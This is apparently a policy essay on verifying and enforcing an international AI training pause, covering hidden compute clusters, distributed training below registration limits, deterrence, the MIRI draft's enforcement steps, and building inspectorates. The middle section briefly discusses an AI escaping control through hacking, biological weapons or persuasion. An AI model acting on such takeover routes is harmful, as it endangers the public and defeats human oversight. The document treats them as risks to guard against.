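The compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year at the historical rate used in the MIRI draft, but the table treats it as fixed. A capability that now needs 10^27 FLOP, or about 80,000 H100s running for a year, would need about 9,000 H100s after two years, about 1,000 after four and about 110 after six. The last three figures happen to be close to the three cluster sizes in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. After two years the cluster would be just too small for satellites to detect reliably, and after six it would fit in a shipping container.

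The threefold rate probably wouldn't last under a pause. It comes from years when large companies ran huge numbers of experiments on ever-larger clusters. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The estimate isn't based on a study, but if it is even roughly right, limiting compute would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. If the requirement fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would take more than five years to drop from 80,000 H100s to 9,000.

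Chips also improve, as the forecast for Google's Omaha site showed, and this makes any given threshold harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a separate trend from better algorithms, which force the authorities to lower the threshold. They leave open whether new detection methods could keep up or whether no method works below some cluster size.

Nobody expects a verification system to work indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, a deal between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Modest measures could slow progress toward that point, but stopping it completely might take authoritarian ones. The scenario's plan is therefore to finish the work within a decade or two.

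In the meantime, the MIRI draft would ban work on more efficient general-purpose training, while Plan A would make all AI research public. Publication would let every country see what the others are doing, but it would also give any useful discovery to a hidden project. Plan A would therefore get most of its progress from additional chips and hold back algorithmic progress, since a covert project can copy ideas but not chips. This works as long as the restraint on algorithms holds.

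A critic in the scenario's discussion thread also wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another, as governments have done with nuclear weapons design. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though he was open to them if the political will appeared. Another participant argued that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could then run it in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad news and defended secrecy only as a way to buy time. Compute controls seem to reach their limit here, because a hidden cluster running such an algorithm would not need to be large.

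### Training across many sites

So far a hidden cluster has meant chips in one building or a few neighboring ones. But researchers have been developing ways to train a single model across many distant sites that exchange results only occasionally. Each site could then be too small for an agreement to require its owner to register it.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how much computation an evader could do this way. Rahman works at MIRI, so he was testing his own institute's proposal. He assumed that the evader had up to two years and used sites linked by ordinary internet connections, each with at most 16 H100-equivalents, the registration limit in the MIRI draft. In the simulation, the evader could reach 10^24 FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion.

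A small company could therefore afford to reach the strictest limit, and a rich individual could afford to reach the next one. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP costs more than 120 times as much for ten times the compute, mainly because the separate copies of the model drift apart and merging them wastes much of the work. By Rahman's estimate, the $3.8 billion run at 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one that a normal data center could train with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

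These are simulations, and the larger ones extrapolate well beyond published research. Rahman says his assumptions are typically pessimistic about how well the techniques scale, and he revised one in the evader's favor after a new experiment did much better than he expected. Later techniques may well lower the costs further.

The result mostly undermines searches for buildings. Rahman writes that heat and electricity use would not reveal sites this small, and that a regulator who found one might be unable to prove it was part of a larger run. But the operator would still have to obtain the chips. Rahman recommends whistleblower protection, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration limits based on memory as well as speed. Most of these focus on chip purchases or the people involved, so they work the same way however many sites hold the chips.

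Distributed training looks like a minor problem for now if the ban covers training above 10^27 FLOP, but it is a serious one if the limit is 10^24. A government that adopts the stricter limit would need to account for small groups of chips as well as clusters.

### Whether a small hidden project matters

People who agree on roughly how many chips could stay hidden still disagree about whether to worry. The main argument against worrying is that a hidden project would be much smaller than the open ones. In Plan A, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so a hidden project with 500,000 would have one chip for every 200 that the open projects use. Plan A predicts that the hidden project would fall far behind, because compute drives so much of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that even a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need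 "north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

This argument works well for military rivalry but less well for accidents. A rival with a slightly better AI can't easily overpower a country that has 200 times as many chips. But the danger that an AI system will escape human control depends on how capable that system is, and the number of chips elsewhere gives only indirect protection. The hidden project would also have the least oversight of any, since nobody outside it could check its safety measures.

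Even 0.75% of the world's compute can be a great deal in absolute terms, as one reader of the scenario showed with a rough comparison to the brain. By some estimates, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would then have the raw processing power of at least 1.5 million brains. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, though, and the comparison is little help in predicting when anyone could write software to match a brain.

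The relative argument also weakens as a pause gets stricter. One alternative to Plan A would dismantle much of the chip supply chain and leave the world with little AI compute for decades. A participant in the Plan A discussion pointed out that a covert project with 100,000 chips would have little advantage in a world full of AI but might have a large one in a world without it.

A defender of dismantling replied that such a project couldn't turn a clever AI into power without building factories, robots and more chips, all of which would stand out in a world that had given them up. Under Plan A, by contrast, the cheats could try to seize some of the huge legal clusters and robot workforces that would already exist. This argument is convincing about a slow industrial takeover, but less so about hacking, biological weapons or persuasion, which don't require a large robot army.

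The same defender expected a hidden cluster to shrink as its chips wore out, arguing that most AI chips break after about five years. That may be too hopeful, since companies replace chips after a few years largely because newer ones are cheaper to run. At the replacement rate of the American supercomputing center mentioned earlier, a cluster of 500,000 chips would still have about 478,000 working after a decade, although failures usually become more common as hardware ages.

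A hidden cluster could also be valuable even if it gave no decisive advantage on its own. Arms agreements often collapse, and if the pause did, a government with a secret project would already have trained staff and a better model. Planners may see that as insurance, which is a more tempting reason to cheat than world domination.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when someone detects a violation and leave open what response would deter one. In the simplest model, cheating is unattractive when:

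chance of discovery × cost of discovery > expected gain

Suppose a government expects to gain $100 billion from a secret project. If it thinks the chance of discovery is 72%, a penalty worth more than about $139 billion should deter it. If it thinks the chance is only 18% because the run will be over in two months, the penalty has to exceed about $556 billion.

A cheater who is discovered faces consequences only if other governments believe the evidence and act on it. Suppose those governments have a 72% chance of finding the cluster, a 60% chance of convincing enough allies, and a 50% chance of agreeing on a response. The chance that the cheater faces consequences is then 0.72 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 22%. Better diplomacy could therefore deter as much cheating as better satellites, and might be cheaper.

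The expected gain is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A leader who thinks superintelligence would give his country permanent control of the world may see a gain too large for any penalty to offset, while one who thinks it would probably kill everyone, including him, sees no gain at all. Some critics of Plan A rely on the second case, arguing that two governments frightened enough to sign a strict deal would be too frightened to cheat on it.

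The counterargument is that fear affects where governments set the limit more than whether they obey it. If both sides believe AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a low limit. Each could then gain by secretly going a little above it, to a level that seems risky but not suicidal. This resembles ordinary cheating on arms agreements, and it is the safer assumption for anyone designing inspections. But governments sometimes keep promises they could gain by breaking, so a system that catches most cheating may be good enough.

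A cheater also risks losing its legal chips, a kind of penalty that most treaties lack. In Plan A, each side keeps its large data centers where the other could destroy them, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A country that owned 20 million legal H100-equivalents would risk all of them for 500,000 hidden ones. The threat is weaker under the MIRI draft, where the legal chips do much less valuable work, and it doesn't deter a government with few legal chips to lose.

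Outsiders have doubted that governments would go along with any of this. Semafor's *View* calls the scenario's measures against cheating "pretty far-out" and compares its picture of world leadership to a fairy tale. The complaint about leadership matters for deterrence, because a threat to punish cheating works only if leaders seem likely to carry it out.

### The responses in MIRI's draft

Under the MIRI draft, a member that suspects another first asks it to explain. If the answer isn't good enough, the matter goes to the coalition's technical body and its Executive Council. The council may then agree to a challenge inspection. Except in emergencies, members would next try economic and diplomatic pressure, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

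If that fails, the draft allows "protective actions", which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centers. These are a last resort and must be necessary and proportionate. A government that uses force has to state publicly what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it will stop. It may not use the opportunity to take territory or overthrow the other government. Members promise not to retaliate against a protective action that follows these rules, or to treat it as aggression. The provisions also cover countries that never joined, which haven't made that promise.

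The responses differ in how quickly they would stop a training run and how much harm they would do if the accusation were wrong.

| Response | Effect on a running cluster | Harm if the accusation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | None | Slight embarrassment |
| Challenge inspection | Can stop it within days if the host cooperates | Some loss of secrets |
| Sanctions | Little for months or years | Economic damage, mostly reversible |
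| Sabotage or seizure | Can stop it at once | A serious diplomatic crisis |
| Military strike | Can stop it at once | Deaths and possibly a war |

Sanctions would work too slowly to stop an AI training run. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear program in 2006, and Iran didn't agree to interim limits until 2013. A cluster of 500,000 chips could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. Sanctions could still make a government regret cheating, and the prospect of them might deter the next government from trying.

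### Escalation and weak proof

The obvious objection to using force is that the countries most likely to cheat on a large scale have nuclear weapons. An American strike on a data center in China, or a Chinese strike on one in Virginia, could start a war that killed more people than most AI accidents would. Both sides know this, so each may doubt that the other would carry out its threat. Scher and colleagues accept the danger of war because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that thinks that risk is much lower would be foolish to follow them, and even one that agrees might reasonably prefer to sabotage the cluster and deny it.

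Threats of force against a non-nuclear country are more believable, but carrying them out can backfire. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded its weapons work in secret. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. A strike on a hidden cluster might similarly end the inspections needed to find others.

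Strikes also make sense only against large targets. Nobody would bomb a city block to destroy ten servers, and a training run spread over many small sites has no single building to hit. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the host country's police would have to do most of the enforcement against small clusters.

The evidence may not be good enough to justify an attack in any case. In the earlier example, a refused inspection raised the chance that a site was hiding a cluster to 70%, under fairly favorable assumptions. A government that attacked every such site would be wrong three times in ten. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after its intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but Iraq had no stockpiles. An accusation about AI would be even harder for outsiders to judge, because a data center looks the same whether its work is forbidden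 or permitted, and the accuser may refuse to reveal the spy or intercept behind the claim.

A government that wanted to damage a rival's economy could also deliberately make a false accusation, claiming that an ordinary data center was training a forbidden model. The draft's ban on ulterior motives wouldn't prevent this, because the government could hide its motive.

When proof is weak, governments do best to match each measure to the strength of the evidence. A 5% chance of a violation is enough to ask for a visit. At 70%, other governments could halt chip shipments and demand that the host cut the site's power until inspectors arrive. An innocent owner would lose a few days' work. Only near-certainty combined with a refusal to shut down could justify an attack. This approach gives a fast cheater some time, which may be too much for the largest clusters. But it also lets an honest government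 clear itself with little disruption, so even a cautious ally would find it hard to dismiss continued refusal to cut the power as evidence of cheating.

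## Building enforcement capacity before it is needed

A large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run in about two months, which is less time than it takes to train most inspectors. Whoever enforces a pause will therefore depend at first on the staff, records and legal powers already in place when it begins. The closest thing to a compute inspectorate today is the small American export control agency, BIS.

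### What BIS has to work with

Bureau of Industry and Security staff made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of them, and all but 54 came after the goods had shipped. The total covers every kind of controlled good, so the number of checks on AI chips must be lower.

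BIS's end-use checks would be enough for only a high compute threshold, even if each one had tested an AI chip picked at random from the world's 20 million. Finding evidence that 80,000 chips are missing would take about 750 random checks, which BIS could do in five months. Finding evidence that 800 are missing would take about 75,000 checks, or 41 years of work. This comparison is slightly unfair to BIS, because one end-use check can cover a whole consignment. But the US government approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies in six months, and each check would have had to cover about 490 of them even if BIS had spent a full year's checks on those chips alone.

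The bureau's head, Kessler, told Congress in July that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The table compares the resources he described with his request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The bureau-wide totals come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
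| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The orders in the Supermicro case alone were worth more than ten times the bureau's 2026 budget. Kessler said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but his request would little more than double its staff. Testing every chip once a year would take about 1,850 people.

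Most of the new staff would be investigators. The request includes 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The engineers would rule on licenses and testify in criminal cases. They would probably be hardest to replace under a pause because they could tell a working AI server from a dummy.

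The effect of having 65 officials abroad is harder to estimate. If the present 25 made all the embassy checks in the annual report, they averaged about 65 checks each, and 65 officials would make about 4,200 at that rate. But Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported only 12 overseas export control officers in June 2025, so either BIS roughly doubled its overseas staff in a year or the two figures count different posts.

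Congress hasn't settled on an amount. The House bill includes the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The committee approved it 32 to 28 in May, according to American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, released in November, would provide $414.2 million. Neither had become law by late November, when a stopgap was funding the government largely at 2026 levels until December 11. Akin considers another stopgap increasingly likely in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

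Congress may not fully fund even a large budget request. The administration asked for $303 million in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and Congress gave $235 million.

The bureau has grown slowly. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the bureau's funding doubled from 2013 to 2024 but rose only 52% after inflation. Enforcement positions went from 171 to 247. At the same annual percentage rate, going from 299 to 669 would take about 24 years. Funding does grow faster in crises, since 60% of the new money arrived in 2022 and 2023, largely because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But more than half of the positions added since 2013 went to a new office that protects communications technology, and about 9% of the bureau's funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

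GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce. BIS had drawn one up in 2016 to guide its budgets through 2022, but stopped mentioning it after 2017. Officials couldn't tell the auditors why, because the employees who had worked on the plan had left.

Staff also need leaders who will let them act. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had added no companies to its main trade blacklist since October 2025. BIS has since added Megaspeed. She also complained that licenses took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. But the bureau's figure for 2024 was 60, so most of that slowdown came before the current leadership. The 20% staff loss she cited is for the whole Commerce Department, so it doesn't show how many people BIS lost.

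### Computer systems that don't share

A pause would require registers that several governments can search, but BIS has trouble sharing records even with other departments in Washington. It processes license applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State through a separate classified one. It keeps background reports on foreign buyers in a third system, also classified, which few people in those departments can access.

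Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know such a report exists. Officials in the reviewing departments said they had sometimes recommended refusing a license just to start a dispute procedure that would require BIS to share more information. BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernizing its systems, which looks very small for an agency that handles about 30,000 applications a year.

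The bureau also lacks commercially available data. In *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the Republican senator recalls how TSMC made millions of processor dies that reached Huawei through another company, Sophgo. A firm that analyzes chips by taking them apart noticed and told TSMC, which told BIS. A subscription to such a firm's reports would be cheap and useful for any pause authority, since an undeclared chip may turn up in a product before anyone finds the factory records.

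A bill in Congress, the *Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act*, is meant to fix some of this with better data analysis and supply chain tools. In 2026, the House Rules Committee published similar text as a proposed amendment, which would also have BIS reassess its staffing as the new systems arrive.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports the budget increase, argues that chip smuggling runs through places with limited enforcement capacity. Part of the problem in Singapore and Malaysia is a lack of legal powers. Singapore's ministers have said they aren't obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, although they expect companies to take those controls into account. In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about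 who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from the country, or moves them through it, to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. The rule makes an undeclared shipment illegal whatever the seller believed, so prosecutors don't have to prove that someone lied. But officers can enforce it only when they recognize that a shipment contains these chips.

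Singapore's Changi airport handled about two million tonnes of air freight in 2024. Ten servers holding 80 H100s weigh about 1.3 tonnes, less than a millionth of that. Figures for how many officials in either country check AI chips are hard to find, but no plausible number could open enough crates to find those servers by chance. Officers would need a tip or a mismatch in the paperwork.

### How long inspectorates have taken to build

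Governments have built several inspectorates for weapons treaties, and most took years.

| Inspectorate or power | Starting point | Ready | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF missile inspections | Signed December 1987 | First inspections, July 1988 | 7 months |
| X-ray scanner for INF missiles | In force June 1988 | Operating in early 1990 | About 20 months |
| START nuclear inspections | Signed July 1991 | First inspections, March 1995 | 3 years 7 months |
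| Chemical weapons inspections | Signed January 1993 | First inspections, June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
| Access to US chemical companies for those inspectors | In force April 1997 | First company inspections, May 2000 | 3 years |
| Wider nuclear inspections after Iraq | Secret program found in 1991 | Model agreement, May 1997 | About 6 years |
| The same agreement in the United States | Secret program found in 1991 | In force January 2009 | More than 17 years |

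The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency for the INF Treaty in January 1988 and had teams in the Soviet Union by July. It moved that quickly partly by staffing them with officers, missile specialists and Russian speakers whom the armed forces had been training for decades. There is no comparable pool of people who know both chip factories and inspection. The equipment was also ready much later than the people, as the scanner's late start shows.

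New UN inspections in Iraq began only 19 days after the Security Council demanded them on November 8, 2002. The UN had created the inspection body almost three years earlier and had since trained more than 200 experts, most of whom kept their ordinary jobs until the body called them. A compute authority could copy this by training engineers from chip companies and data centers as reserves, which would cost much less than employing them all.

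Inspections of American chemical companies were delayed by three years, even though the chemical weapons treaty was in force and its inspectors were ready. Congress didn't pass the law that let them into company sites until October 1998, and officials took another year to write the rules. Search powers for a pause could easily take as long. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the spring of 2025, and it was still pending in December 2026.

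Nuclear safeguards grew slowly after the discovery in Iraq, even though they had urgent political support and an existing agency. Member states kept the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget roughly flat after inflation until 2003, so the agency had to develop ways to look for undeclared work with almost the same budget that had paid for checking declared work.

### What takes the time

Training delays the start, but recruitment limits the size. A new inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission typically needs up to two years to qualify, and someone who has to judge a fab's reject rate would first need experience of working in one. The number of inspectors then depends on how many join and how many leave. If 10% leave each year:

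inspectors after n years = 10 × yearly intake × (1 − 0.9^n)

An authority that trained 300 people a year would need just over nine years to reach 1,850 staff. If it trained 600 a year, it would need between three and four years. Fabs and cloud companies want the same engineers and can pay more, so staff losses might be higher than assumed here.

Outside experts could cover part of the gap. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill that would create committees to advise BIS on controls for chips and AI. Their members would sign non-disclosure agreements and serve for three years. Advisers can tell inspectors what to look for, but they can't monitor factory exits overnight.

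Money can speed up recruitment but can't recover lost records. American exporters only have to keep their paperwork for five years, so a seller may lawfully have thrown away the invoices for an A100 shipped in 2020 or 2021. Every year without a register also adds chips whose history someone will have to reconstruct. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world's stock grows from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 200 million at the end of 2028, slightly more than doubling each year. At that rate, about 43 million would be unregistered if registration at the factory began at the end of 2026, and about 93 million if it began a year later.

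Sensors have a similar problem, because inspectors can't recognize an unusual reading until they know what is normal. When the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced swipe tests for traces of uranium in 1996, it began by collecting baseline samples at declared enrichment plants and laboratories. The organization preparing for a ban on nuclear tests found that factories making medical isotopes release the same radioactive xenon as an underground explosion. Its scientists have spent years measuring those emissions so that they can subtract them from their sensor readings.

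A rough calculation shows how much history a chip factory would need. Suppose an honest plant's yield varies from month to month with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and a cheat reports it one point too low. For that difference to be twice its statistical error:

1 ÷ months before + 1 ÷ months after = 1 ÷ 16

Inspectors would need 16 months of data after the cheating began if they had a very long baseline, and 32 months if the baseline covered 32 months. If the baseline covered 16 months or less, no amount of later data would be enough. Even in 16 months, the large plant in the earlier example would have diverted 96,000 dies, so inspectors would still need physical counts. The baseline also has to come from before anyone had a reason to falsify it.

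### Barnett's closing window

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that if governments wait until they are worried to start preparing, they may find a pause much harder or impossible to enforce. Barnett works at MIRI and uses its draft treaty as the system governments might one day want. He lists 15 developments that could put that system out of reach, and judges four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

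Barnett worries about the absolute number of chips outside the few large data centers that hold most of the world's AI computing power. As the total stock grows, governments could track a larger share of it and still have more hidden chips to find. Smuggled chips are especially hard to track because they may have no formal records. He considers the wide spread of chips difficult to reverse, but thinks tracking new production would be considerably easier as long as few factories can make the chips.

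He ranks better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. A training run that now takes a year on 80,000 H100s could be done in the same time on a single H100 after about ten years at the lower rate, or less than three at the higher one. Even if a pause slows this progress, a government that plans on the lower rate could have far less time than it expects.

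The most serious change would come if somebody trained a dangerous model before the pause. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, and nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Enforcers would then have to monitor or remove clusters thousands of times smaller than those they had prepared for. This is probably Barnett's best argument for preparing early, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast algorithms will improve.

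Nobody can say where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting before there is clear evidence. That reasoning would justify early action against almost any feared technology, and it is persuasive only if the early steps are cheap. Barnett says they are, but he doesn't estimate their cost.

For now, he recommends measures well short of a pause. Governments should locate existing stocks of chips, strengthen action against smuggling, and require that new chips work only if their location is verified. They should also fund research on distinguishing training from other workloads, because current monitoring methods are mostly prototypes. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities, their hardware and any incidents, with protection for whistleblowers. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their major data centers are.

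Two of Barnett's recommendations may partly defeat their own purpose. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent from cloud companies, which would keep the hardware in a few large buildings. But this would make those companies richer, and he lists the lobbying power of AI companies among the threats to a future pause. He would also use export controls on chip-making machines to keep the supply chain concentrated. These controls slow other countries down, but they have given China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

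### What to do first

The table orders the work by lead time. The times are rough estimates based on the precedents above and the earlier figures for location checks.

| Step | Start before a pause by | Useful if no pause comes? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve sales records and register new chips | As long as possible | Yes, against smuggling and theft |
| Negotiate mutual inspections | 5 years or more | Partly, since exchanging data can reduce suspicion |
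| Put secure location checks in new chips | 3 to 5 years | Yes, for export controls |
| Recruit and train inspectors and reserves | 2 to 4 years | Yes, for end-use checks |
| Pass registration and inspection laws | 2 to 3 years | Partly, for export controls and grid planning |
| Collect baselines from factories and power grids | 2 to 3 years | The grid data yes, the factory data very little |
| Run trial inspections | 1 year | Yes, for improving end-use checks |
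| Buy seals, meters and test equipment | 6 to 12 months | Very little |

Records are the first priority because they are the only item that can't be bought later with more money. Keeping them is also cheap and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a pause is a good idea. The Commerce Department could tell exporters of AI chips to keep their paperwork for fifteen years instead of five, and ask chipmakers to save the serial numbers in every shipment.

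Trial inspections deserve more attention because they could supply the missing detection rates and would be easy to run. A government could pay a company to hide 80 real chips in one of its buildings, then give a team of inspectors the area's electricity records and a month to search. If the team succeeded in 14 of 20 such trials, the true success rate would probably be between 46% and 88%. That range is wide, but it would be the first measured figure for a method that treaties would depend on.

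Preparing to enforce a treaty can be useful even if the treaty never takes effect. Countries signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 and it still isn't in force, but its monitoring network now has more than 300 working stations and laboratories. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests and also provides data for tsunami warnings.

### Is it worth paying for?

BIS wants an extra $215 million for 2027, which would buy about 6,100 H100s. A larger inspectorate would therefore cost little compared with the industry it oversees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

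The bureau's penalties reached $324 million in 2025, more than its budget, but fines are an unreliable way to fund staff. One company, Cadence Design Systems, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties, and an inspectorate that prevented violations would collect fewer fines. It is better to defend the spending as insurance. If full preparation cost $500 million a year for ten years, and the chance that governments would want a pause in that time was 5%, being ready would have to be worth at least $100 billion when the pause came. Anyone who shares the MIRI authors' fears would easily accept that, while someone who thinks the danger is remote should pay only for the steps that are useful even without a pause.

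A standing inspectorate can also decay, because inspectors with nothing to inspect lose their skills or leave. The fate of BIS's 2016 plan shows how quickly institutional knowledge is lost. Working on export cases would keep inspectors in practice, but the risk of decay is another reason to favor reserves over a large permanent staff.

### Surveillance before there is a pause

Civil liberties groups would have good grounds to object to a register of chips and large electricity users while no pause is in force. Officials would collect the data for a need that might never arise, and would be tempted to find other uses for it. Tax authorities and police would ask for access, and a government could use its knowledge of who owns computing power to pressure critics or reward friends.

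Some of that risk is avoidable. Chip companies could hold the detailed records themselves and give the government only digital fingerprints of them. A law could set a size below which nobody has to register, forbid other uses of the records, and expire after five years unless lawmakers renewed it. These limits are easier to pass in calm times than in a crisis, when a frightened government demands everything at once, and that is a reason to legislate early. But the limits don't protect anyone from a government that ignores its own laws.

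Forcing small users to rent would also concentrate more power in the five companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. Universities and small firms could keep their own chips if they registered them, though inspectors would then have more sites to visit. The extra inspections seem worthwhile while no pause is in force.

### An agency built to compete with China

BIS exists to keep technology away from American rivals, above all China. Its agents learn to treat Chinese buyers as suspects, and much of what they know is in classified systems. Under a joint pause, the United States would have to share chip records with Chinese officials and admit Chinese inspectors to American data centers. Beijing might see every new BIS agent as another threat to Chinese industry and be less willing to sign any agreement.

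The INF inspectors are an encouraging precedent. Many had spent their careers preparing to fight the Soviet Union, and within months they were escorting Soviet officers around American bases. Knowing an opponent's tricks helps an inspector, and staff are easier to transfer than computer systems. BIS also has some experience hosting inspections, because it helps American chemical companies receive international inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty.

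A larger BIS would still not necessarily be able to run a joint system later. The chip register should be unclassified and separate from the license files from the beginning, in a format that other countries can read. American and Chinese engineers could also test seals, meters and location checks together before either government agrees to use them. Without this work, the United States could have 669 enforcement positions but no system that China would trust.

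### Hoarding before the deadline

Preparation may also prompt buyers to stock up. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban could stockpile chips to have unmonitored ones afterward, and the AI Futures Project, in its estimate of a hidden Chinese project, assumes that diversion starts a year before the deal. Buyers do react to rules they expect. In December 2012, when Americans expected stricter gun laws after a school shooting, the FBI ran almost 50% more background checks for gun buyers than a year earlier. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 as Dutch export controls approached, though ASML was also filling old orders.

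The amount of hoarding depends on what governments do first. If they start by announcing a future limit, buyers have a year or two to hoard chips without leaving much of a trail. If they start with record-keeping and a factory register, which today's smuggling is enough to justify, the register will show an unusually large order from any hoarder who buys through normal channels. Factories also can't suddenly make many more chips, so a hoarder mostly has to outbid other customers, who will notice.

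A government with its own fabs could still hoard chips without buying any. Outsiders can't estimate how many AI chips China makes, and a Chinese official might say that they can't estimate how many are in classified American programs either. Exchanging production figures early would help, even if neither side could fully verify the other's, because each would have committed to a number before it knew which false number would benefit it.
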